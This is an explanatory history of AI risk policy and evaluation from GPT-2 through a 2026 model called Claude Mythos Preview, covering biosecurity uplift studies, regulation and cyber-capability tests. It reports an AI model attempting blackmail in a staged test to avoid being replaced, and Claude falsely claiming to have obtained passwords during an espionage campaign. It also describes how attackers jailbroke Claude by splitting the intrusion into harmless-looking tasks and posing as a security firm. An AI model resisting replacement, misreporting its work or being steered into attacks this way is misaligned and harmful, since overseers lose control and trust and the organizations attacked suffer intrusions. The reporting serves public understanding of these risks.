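The final increase in model size made GPT-2's text only slightly more credible, which made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extra training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI also built a detector that recognized about 95 per cent of the largest model's output, but considered it too inaccurate to use alone. If it also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human writing, and GPT-2 had written 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website, the detector would flag 95 of GPT-2's posts and 495 posts written by people.

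By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though it acknowledged that it could not see everything. Several people had by then reproduced all or part of the model. One of them, Vanya Cohen, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because such models were the best tools for spotting their own text. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, agreed that GPT-2 was too easy to copy for the delay to matter much, but thought it might set a useful precedent. Huyen's view has held up best, since the staged release provided a few months' delay and some measurements, and later developers used the same approach for models that were much harder to reproduce.

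Governments did almost nothing about language models. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, testified to the House Intelligence Committee in June 2019, but the members were mainly interested in fake video. AP's *'Deepfakes' called new election threat, with no easy fix* (2019) reports that they were still thinking about a recent, crudely altered video of the House speaker, Nancy Pelosi. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), Clark admitted that OpenAI did not know how to gather systematic evidence about the threat or weigh it against the benefits of publishing. OpenAI had asked governments to start measuring what AI systems could do, but no government set up a body to do so until 2023.

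GPT-2 was soon obsolete. In 2020 OpenAI released its next model, GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. The predicted misuse came more slowly and had less effect than the headlines had suggested. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that covert propaganda operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its models, but that none had gained a much larger audience as a result.

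### Forty thousand toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company, used AI to look for drugs for rare diseases. When a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats invited it to speak about misuse, its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and the scientist Fabio Urbina used their software, MegaSyn, which normally helped them avoid toxic molecules, to look for toxic ones instead. In less than six hours, on a 2015 Mac, it proposed 40,000. Some were known chemical weapons, and it predicted that many of the new ones would be more toxic than an established nerve agent, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

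Urbina and Ekins were uncomfortable enough to stop there. They made none of the molecules, published a short paper in 2022 and briefed the White House science office. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe thought they were right to stop once they had shown a possible threat. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins, thought that such rapid searches could speed up weapons development. But Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes, said that ideas which worked in theory had repeatedly failed in practice in those programmes.

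The 2026 review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design program towards harm, but not that any particular new molecule was toxic, because nobody tested one. Someone who wanted a weapon would still have to make the substance, survive making it and find a way to deliver it.

The researchers proposed that developers check users' credentials and offer drug-design software only through an online service that could limit requests. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considered regulation premature without evidence that the software made weapons easier to build. The proposal also had a practical weakness, because nobody can supervise a copy running on an old desktop computer. The experiment got plenty of press coverage and attention from officials, but no rule on drug-design software followed.

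### Test tubes at the White House

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which let anyone with a web browser use a language model. Analysts estimated that it had 100 million users within two months. Officials could now try the technology themselves, and warnings about it no longer came only from specialists.

In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a small box to a briefing for officials next door to the West Wing. Hersman and Nelson (2026) write in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that it held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if properly assembled. Casagrande told the officials that a chatbot had given him the recipe. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) gives more of the credit to the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who had questioned ChatGPT and packed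 the box for a colleague to take. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) opened with the briefing.

The box was dramatic but weak evidence. Esvelt and Casagrande already knew a lot of biology, so they could tell correct answers from wrong ones. Nobody had checked how much of the recipe someone with similar knowledge could have found with a search engine. The pieces in the test tubes were also unassembled, and assembling them may be the hardest part.

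In July Dario Amodei took a similar warning to the Senate. He and Clark had both worked on the GPT-2 announcement before leaving OpenAI with other colleagues in 2021 to found Anthropic. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes six months of tests with biosecurity experts. Amodei said that some steps in making a biological weapon required knowledge that was not in textbooks or on Google, and that current models could supply part of it, "but incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of it within two or three years unless developers added safeguards.

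Senators of both parties expressed alarm, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). The Washington Times (2023) reported that Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, wanted a new agency to regulate AI and thought the danger might arrive even sooner. The senators had to take much of this on trust because Anthropic described its findings only in outline and offered details in private. This was sensible for such a subject, but it left outsiders unable to check the findings.

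Amodei asked for tighter security around chips and models, compulsory safety tests before release, and money for the science of testing. He admitted that strict tests might substantially slow AI development. Congress passed none of these proposals. Four days before the hearing, seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had promised the White House to test their models for such dangers, but the promises were voluntary.

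### Bletchley and the first testing institutes

Britain moved faster, announcing £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and holding an international summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. It committed them to little beyond further cooperation.

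The new testing bodies mattered more. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and several leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. On the first day of the summit, the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, announced an American institute within NIST, the standards agency that had taken over the security of civilian government computers after 1987. Amodei had suggested NIST for this work in July.

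Neither institute could demand access to a model or stop its release, so both depended on the companies' cooperation. Congress gave the American one only about $10 million for its first year. The two still tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together in late 2024. For the first time, governments had staff who could examine a developer's claims about danger themselves.

### Executive Order 14110

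On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (White House, 2023), usually known by its number, 14110. It used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were a model that could make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, one that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities automatically, and one that could escape human control by deception. The second example closely matches the ability in Mythos that alarmed governments two and a half years later.

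A model counted as dual-use even if its developer had added safeguards. This was wise, since users might get around them or someone might steal the model.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected their models from theft and how the models performed in *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to three things:

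- any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³ operations
- any computing cluster in one data centre with fast internal connections and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second.

A cluster of that size, running at full theoretical speed, would take about eleven and a half days to reach the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations and under 17 minutes to reach the biological threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023, at about a fifth of the general threshold, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models.

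Computing power is easy to measure before anyone has tested a model, and a high threshold spared small companies. But computing power is a poor measure of what a model can do. Amodei had told the Senate that training methods were becoming about twice as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer would need only 10²⁵ operations after a little over three years to match a model that once needed 10²⁶. The order allowed the department to update the thresholds, but a specialized program like MegaSyn would almost certainly have stayed below any of them.

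The order required companies to report test results, but they did not need permission to release a model. Until NIST wrote guidance, they had to report only the tests they had chosen to run. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, like many other accounts, overstates these demands by describing the order as instructing companies to test models for safety before release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finished it.

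### Measuring uplift

The claims of 2023 did not establish how much a chatbot added to what a person could already do, which researchers call *uplift*. They measure it by giving similar people the same task, letting only some of them use the model, and comparing the results. Two such studies appeared in January 2024.

The RAND Corporation published early findings in October 2023 that led to headlines about chatbots helping to plan biological attacks, but its full study found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were between teams with and without a language model. Twelve teams of three people spent up to seven weeks planning a fictional attack, with no more than 80 hours of work per person. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Experts scored how workable the plans were from 1 to 9, and the scores were low for all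 teams.

OpenAI recruited 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and half students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. The experts used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone answered questions about the stages of producing a biological threat, and graders marked the answers out of 10:

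| Average gain with GPT-4 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI called this at most a mild uplift, because none of the gains was statistically significant. But each group had only about 25 experts. If individual scores typically varied by two points, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 0.88 about one time in eight. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI had also used a strict correction for testing many results at once, which made a real effect easier to miss. RAND's study had even fewer groups. Both studies could rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one, and neither tested laboratory work.

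These results calmed the argument considerably. In October 2024, MITRE (2024), a non-profit that advises the US government, still judged chatbots to be about as useful as ordinary web searches for research in certain circumstances. It thought specialized biological software could do more but was harder to use.

Newer models have made these findings out of date. In April 2025 researchers published a test of practical virology problems on which OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent. Virologists averaged 22 per cent, even though they could use the internet and their questions were chosen to match their specialties. In June 2026, according to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI jointly warned that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many biotechnology questions, and called for laws. The 2024 studies described GPT-4 and its rivals fairly, but people kept citing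 them after the models had changed.

### The repeal and the making of CAISI

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration considered the order's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome", according to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site. Three days later Trump ordered a new plan to promote American leadership in AI. He could end the reporting duty on his own because Congress had never put it into law.

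Some of the order's work survived. Its plan to screen purchases of synthetic DNA became a federal framework in April 2024, and in May 2025 Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework rather than abandon screening. The American testing institute also survived, though for a time it seemed likely to close. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as an end to regulation in the name of safety, but CAISI stayed at NIST and kept testing models for dangers in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It also began to examine foreign models, including those from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Britain had renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute in February, keeping the initials and dropping work on bias.

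Peters and Hogwood found that after a peak of attention, federal agencies usually replace an old body and keep most of its functions. The new names made the work easier for sceptical politicians to defend, because security had more supporters than safety in both governments.

In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI a role in assessing biological risks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had asked for this and wanted the tests to focus on pandemics, because dozens of separate biological evaluations would cost too much to sustain. By contrast, Hersman and Nelson think developers already pay too much attention to a lone terrorist with a virus and too little to chemical weapons, explosives and hostile states. It makes sense for a small staff to start with the largest possible harm, but Hersman and Nelson are right that a test about viruses reveals little about a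 model's knowledge of explosives. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that CAISI also test specialized biological design software.

### California's two bills

With no federal law expected, the debate moved to California, where most of the large developers are based. In August 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million, to be able to shut a model down completely, and to hire outside auditors. The attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply.

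OpenAI, Meta, Google and several Democratic members of Congress, including Pelosi, opposed the bill. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Anthropic at first asked for changes and then concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Opponents feared that developers would stop publishing models openly if they might be liable for what other people did with them. Supporters replied that a company spending $100 million on a model could afford to check it.

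Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law based on models' size and cost could give the public false confidence, because smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. The MegaSyn case supports this point, but it is a weak reason to leave the largest models unregulated as well.

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the duty of reasonable care. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and reinstated, in California, part of what Trump had revoked.

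### Claude Opus 4

Amodei's forecast was for the next two or three years. On 22 May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction.

Anthropic acted in this case under its own safety policy from 2023, which sets out levels of protection, much as the NIH guidelines of 1976 had matched laboratories to estimated risks. Opus 4 was the first model released under the third level. The evidence included a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. This difference was much larger than the one OpenAI had measured with GPT-4, though it was still measured on paper and not in a laboratory.

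The main safeguard was a set of *classifiers*, separate AI models that check requests and answers and block those that appear to be about making such weapons. In Anthropic's earlier tests on another model, classifiers had cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but four people had got past every stage of a public challenge in February 2025. Anthropic also tightened its protection against theft of the model, for example by limiting how fast data could leave its systems.

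Much of the press focused on another result from the same release, a staged test in which Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. Coverage of the biological warning tended to omit its qualifications. In *Anthropic's new AI makes it easier for terrorists to create bioweapons*, the newsletter writer Coffey presented as fact a risk that Anthropic had only said it could not rule out.

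On the day of the release, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision, but no federal body required Anthropic's competitors to adopt the same safeguards.

### The espionage report of November 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into only a small number of them. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September, closed the accounts over the following ten days and informed the authorities and the organizations affected.

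The attackers had built a system that divided an attack into small tasks and passed them to Claude, which looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Each task seemed harmless on its own. As a simple jailbreak, they also told Claude that it was working for a security company on a legitimate test. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude sometimes falsely claimed to have obtained working passwords, or secret information that was in fact public.

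Many news organizations repeated Anthropic's description of the campaign as the first of its kind, but security researchers were more doubtful. Kevin Beaumont and others complained that the report gave no technical traces, such as the addresses the attackers had used, which defenders need to search their own networks. Dan Tentler, another specialist, found it hard to believe that attackers got such good results from a model that often refused requests or gave misleading answers to everyone else. The attackers had relied mostly on well-known free tools. Anthropic also had to correct a statement that Claude made thousands of requests a second.

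The missing details were a serious fault, because nobody outside Anthropic could confirm who the attackers were or how much Claude had done. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is also hard to interpret, because it measures how much of the work Claude did, not how difficult that work was, and the human attackers chose the targets and built the system. The basic account is still plausible, and later evidence supports it. PPC Land reports that Google's threat intelligence team has since documented government-aligned attackers using leading models to automate their work.

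Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut called for urgent regulation. LeCun, who had mocked the alarm over GPT-2, replied that companies were scaring him with dubious studies so that governments would regulate openly published models out of existence. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Amodei to testify, and Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tested for dangerous abilities, appeared at a hearing on 17 December. Congress passed no law in response. Anthropic had named no victims and had already closed the accounts, so officials had no emergency to deal with, unlike when Mythos appeared.

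On 11 December, four weeks after the report, Trump signed an order against state AI laws, which he considered inconsistent and costly for companies. His administration did not change its policy on testing new models until the following spring.

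## Claude Mythos Preview, April to June 2026

The Trump administration began to reconsider its hands-off policy in the spring of 2026 because of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Within ten days of its announcement, finance ministers and central bankers were discussing the model, although it had harmed nobody and most of them could not use it.

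### A leak in March

The public first heard of Mythos by accident, when Fortune reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of the model in a publicly searchable store with close to 3,000 other unpublished files (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). The company's publishing software made every uploaded file public unless someone changed a setting. According to the draft, the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", and other models would soon be able to exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers.

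Before the release, Anthropic was privately telling senior officials that Mythos made large cyberattacks much more likely that year, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) later reported that these warnings had begun by about 10 March. About a week before the release, Vice-President JD Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, questioned the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other technology companies about the security of AI models, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). Vance had championed deregulation of AI, but a White House briefing on Mythos worried him, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*.

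In Birkland's account of focusing events, officials and the public learn of an event at the same time. But in this case officials had weeks of notice, which helps explain how two of them could brief the banks on the day of the announcement.

### The announcement and the meeting at the Treasury

On Tuesday 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 large organizations, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promised them up to $100 million worth of free use. They were to search their own systems for flaws and fix them before other developers' models caught up. Defenders got a similar head start with SATAN in 1995, but SATAN looked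 only for flaws that specialists already knew about, whereas Mythos found new ones.

According to Anthropic, Mythos had in a few weeks found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company described three discoveries that developers had already patched:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it
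- a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing the problem
- several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, that Mythos combined so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

Security specialists call combining several flaws *chaining*. One flaw might let an attacker find where in memory a program keeps its record of who is an administrator. Another might let him overwrite a few bytes at a chosen place. Neither is much use alone, but an attacker with both can make himself an administrator. A model that chains flaws well can therefore turn minor ones, which developers often leave for later, into serious ones.

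For unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a *hash*, a short code calculated from a description of the flaw. Changing one letter of the description changes the code completely, and nobody can practically work out the description from the code. Once a patch is out, Anthropic can release the description, and anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the company had written those words by 7 April. Publishing hashes was a better answer to the problem of secret evidence than Amodei had offered the Senate in 2023, but a hash cannot prove that a flaw is serious or that the model found it without help.

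On the same day, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo at the Treasury. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, whose bank was already a Glasswing partner, could not attend. Reuters reported that most of the chief executives were already in Washington for other meetings when the officials invited them. The briefing was not public until Bloomberg reported it on Thursday 9 April.

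The next day Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News and spoke of "a sense of urgency". He also said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had worked everything out. Anthropic's announcement mentions talks with the government but presents the restriction as the company's own choice. On 13 April, Bessent played the meeting down. In Semafor's *Exclusive / Bessent* (2026) he called the reports "overdramatized" and said he had not really meant to sound the alarm, since the chief executives happened to be in town. Yet in the same interview he said cyberattacks had become more likely and more severe.

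Bessent may well have been right about his own intentions, because a private briefing is a mild measure. But when two such senior officials call a meeting at short notice, it sends a signal whatever they intend. The news probably alarmed many people who would have paid little attention to a company's announcement about its own product.

### A government in dispute with the company

All this happened while Anthropic was suing the government. The military wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to allow two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In March the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. President Trump also banned its products across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on 9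 March, at about the time it was warning officials about Mythos.

The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, blocked the wider ban in late March while the case continued. On 8 April, the day after the bankers' meeting, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

The quarrel gave each side a motive to misrepresent the danger. Anthropic, which the government was trying to cut off, had reason to want to look indispensable, and the administration, which had accused Anthropic of endangering American lives, might have welcomed proof that its products were dangerous. People familiar with the bankers' meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence showed the concern was about the financial system and had nothing to do with the dispute. Officials' behaviour is stronger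 evidence that the concern was real, because officials who thought the warning was a stunt would be unlikely to want the model. The NSA was using Mythos by 21 April even though the Defense Department, which oversees it, had labelled the developer a risk, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, planned to meet Amodei about the model on or soon after 17 April.

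The courts later disagreed about the Pentagon's motives, though neither ruling decided how dangerous Mythos was. On 27 August Judge Lin struck down one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she found the Pentagon's continued pursuit of work with Anthropic inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought it reasonable to fear that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

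### Central bankers without access

The alarm spread to other countries within days. Canada's finance ministry and central bank met the country's banks on 10 April, and the Bank of England was preparing to meet the heads of banks and insurers. Policymakers had expected to discuss war in the Middle East, private lending and government debt at the International Monetary Fund and World Bank spring meetings in Washington the following week, but many wanted to talk only about AI, according to *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, a global group of regulators, called the model "a very serious challenge for all of us".

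Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, thought Anthropic had behaved responsibly but saw no framework for governing such models. Some officials wanted a joint international response. Others doubted that governments could agree on one when tensions were so high, or did not want to hold back a technology that might make their economies richer. Bailey warned that rules introduced too early may miss their target or distort the technology, but that governments that wait too long may find it already out of control.

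Most of these officials could not check what they had heard. European regulators complained that they could not test Mythos, so they could not judge how great the threat was. A senior executive at a European bank said the threat was obviously serious if Anthropic's claims were true, "but it is too early to know". The European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, was still considering how to respond. Its head, François-Louis Michaud, said it had worked on cyberattacks for years and was hiring more specialists.

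Access was uneven within the United States too. Axios reported on 21 April that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps banks, power companies and other essential services protect themselves, had received a briefing from Anthropic but did not have the model. CISA therefore knew less about Mythos than some of the many companies that would ask it for advice. CAISI was reportedly testing the model. Over the previous year the administration had reduced CISA's role, and the agency had lost more than a third of its staff.

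Anthropic was in effect deciding who could use one of the strongest hacking tools in existence. Jonathan Iwry, who studies AI accountability at the Wharton business school, told Nolan it was striking how much everyone relied on a few private actors "who aren't accountable to the public". Some supporters of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, wanted Anthropic to release the model so that every defender, not only the company's chosen partners, could search for flaws. Their complaint was fair, because a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may protect more people than a bank does. But a general release would have given attackers the model on the same day, and defenders would have lost their head start.

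TheWrap, citing an April Bloomberg report, says that unauthorized users reached Mythos through an outside vendor and that the administration asked Anthropic to pause any expansion of access. Unauthorized access of this kind is less serious than the spread of PGP in 1991, because the model runs on computers the users don't control and the operator can cut off their accounts.

### What the British tests showed

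Britain's AISI had access to Mythos and published the most useful independent results. One of its two kinds of test was the capture-the-flag task, in which testers hide a piece of text inside a system and the model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts at expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

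Those tasks test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to combine dozens of actions, so AISI had built simulated company networks. One, called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

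AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which imitates an organization that runs industrial equipment:

| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
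| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

With only ten attempts, a model that finishes three could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the difference between three and six successes on the first network might be luck. The result on the second network makes a real difference more likely, because no other model had finished that network.

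The simulations were easier than a real attack. The model started with access to the network, which a real intruder would have to gain first. Nobody was watching for it, the usual defensive software was missing, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. But the scores were still rising when AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write), and an attacker with more money could have let the model continue.

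These results support the core of Anthropic's warning but not the most frightening versions of it. Large banks employ people to watch their networks around the clock, so the tests have little relevance to the institutions whose chief executives Bessent had called in, and more to a town council or a small hospital.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding flaws and exploiting them. On 11 June, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which examined the two claims separately and found much better evidence for the leap in exploiting flaws.

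Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can build an exploit, into a single score. It fitted a straight line to the scores of leading models since early 2025. The line would have reached Mythos's April score about seven months after Mythos did, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the line, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The two intervals overlap, but newer and harder tests separated the models clearly. Anthropic's own trials also showed a large gap between models. When asked to attack the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two fully working exploits and Mythos produced 181.

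It was harder to tell whether Mythos was better at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 organizations recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262 per cent more in May. But spending on the search had also risen, with up to $100 million in free use from Anthropic alone. If a company finds 5 flaws by spending $10,000 on a search with an older model, then 20 by spending $100,000 with Mythos, it can't tell how much of the increase is due to Mythos without also spending $100,000 on a search with the older model.

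The best-known disappointing result came from curl, a small program that much other software uses to transfer data. Its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI inferred from this that older models could already find nearly everything Mythos could. That may be too strong, since curl is among the most carefully checked programs and may have had few flaws left. However, OpenBSD has a similar reputation, and Mythos found a flaw in it that everyone had missed for 27 years.

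AISLE, a security company, tested small, free models on several of the flaws from Anthropic's announcement and found that these models could recognize the flaws too. The comparison favoured the small models, because AISLE gave them the pieces of code that contained the flaws. Spotting a missing check in twenty lines of code is much easier than finding one in a program of several million lines, where a model also has to pass over a huge number of harmless passages. Spencer Whitman of the security company Gray Swan told Nolan that the hard part was finding the flaws and proving that an attacker could use them, and that Mythos reportedly did both by itself.

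Someone could still split a large program into pieces and give each one to a small model. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, thought smaller models might match Mythos this way, though they would need more skilled users and better tools. If so, AISLE's result makes the danger look greater, because the free models were already available to everyone and restricting Mythos would not change that.

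Companies in Project Glasswing described a more practical advantage. Cloudflare reported few false alarms, and both it and Palo Alto Networks said that Mythos could chain minor flaws into serious ones, which helped them decide what to fix first. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said Mythos was as good as an elite human researcher, though the model had found no new kind of flaw. The partners received the model free and may have judged it favorably for that reason. But the advantage is plausible, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so a developer does not have to check it by hand.

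### The argument over hype

Many people suspected from the start that Anthropic's warning about the model was marketing, and some analysts said so within days. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a model too dangerous to release is a powerful advertisement for its maker. A reader of the psychologist Gary Marcus asked whether anyone remembered OpenAI's similar warning about GPT-2.

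Marcus thought Mythos was probably less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he quoted a friend in computer security who complained that nobody outside the company could evaluate the model, and that Anthropic had not made clear what part people had played in the model's discoveries. Yet Marcus praised Anthropic for holding it back. He argued that governments should oversee what companies release because outsiders cannot tell justified panic from advertising. This argument holds whether or not Mythos was as capable as Anthropic claimed.

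Some of the exaggeration came from other people. In April, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, described Mythos as an AI that could break into almost any computer on Earth. He later withdrew the claim in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* He explained that a model may find a serious flaw in a system without finding enough flaws to break in, and that only the best government hackers had ever broken into iPhones remotely. He thought there was a 50% chance that people had overstated the model's abilities.

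Sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5, which scored about as well as Mythos on a range of security tests and which OpenAI launched without a catastrophe or comparable alarm. They concluded that Anthropic had frightened governments about an ordinary step forward. Epoch AI found that the disagreement was partly a misunderstanding. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5, while the partners received a much stronger version in April. Several of the tests were also too easy to show which model was better.

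Wiblin replied that if the two models were equally good, there was more reason for concern, because dangerous abilities were spreading faster than anyone had thought. He considered the lack of disasters weak evidence, because safeguards might be working, break-ins might have gone unnoticed and criminals might be slow to change their methods. He argued that security depends on what models can do, and that it matters little whether Mythos or its predecessors first became dangerous. Monthly security fixes in Firefox rose from 25 in January to 423 in April, and he thought new search software and Mythos had each contributed a lot to the increase.

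Wiblin is right about the danger, but the sceptics' comparison still helps explain the alarm. OpenAI had not claimed that GPT-5.5 was finding severe flaws everywhere, and by the time the model came out, officials had already heard that AI could do this. Kasperson and colleagues argue that people learn less about future danger from a second event of the same kind than from the first. Governments seem to have reacted to the novelty of Anthropic's warning, and to who gave and repeated it, at least as much as to the size of the improvement.

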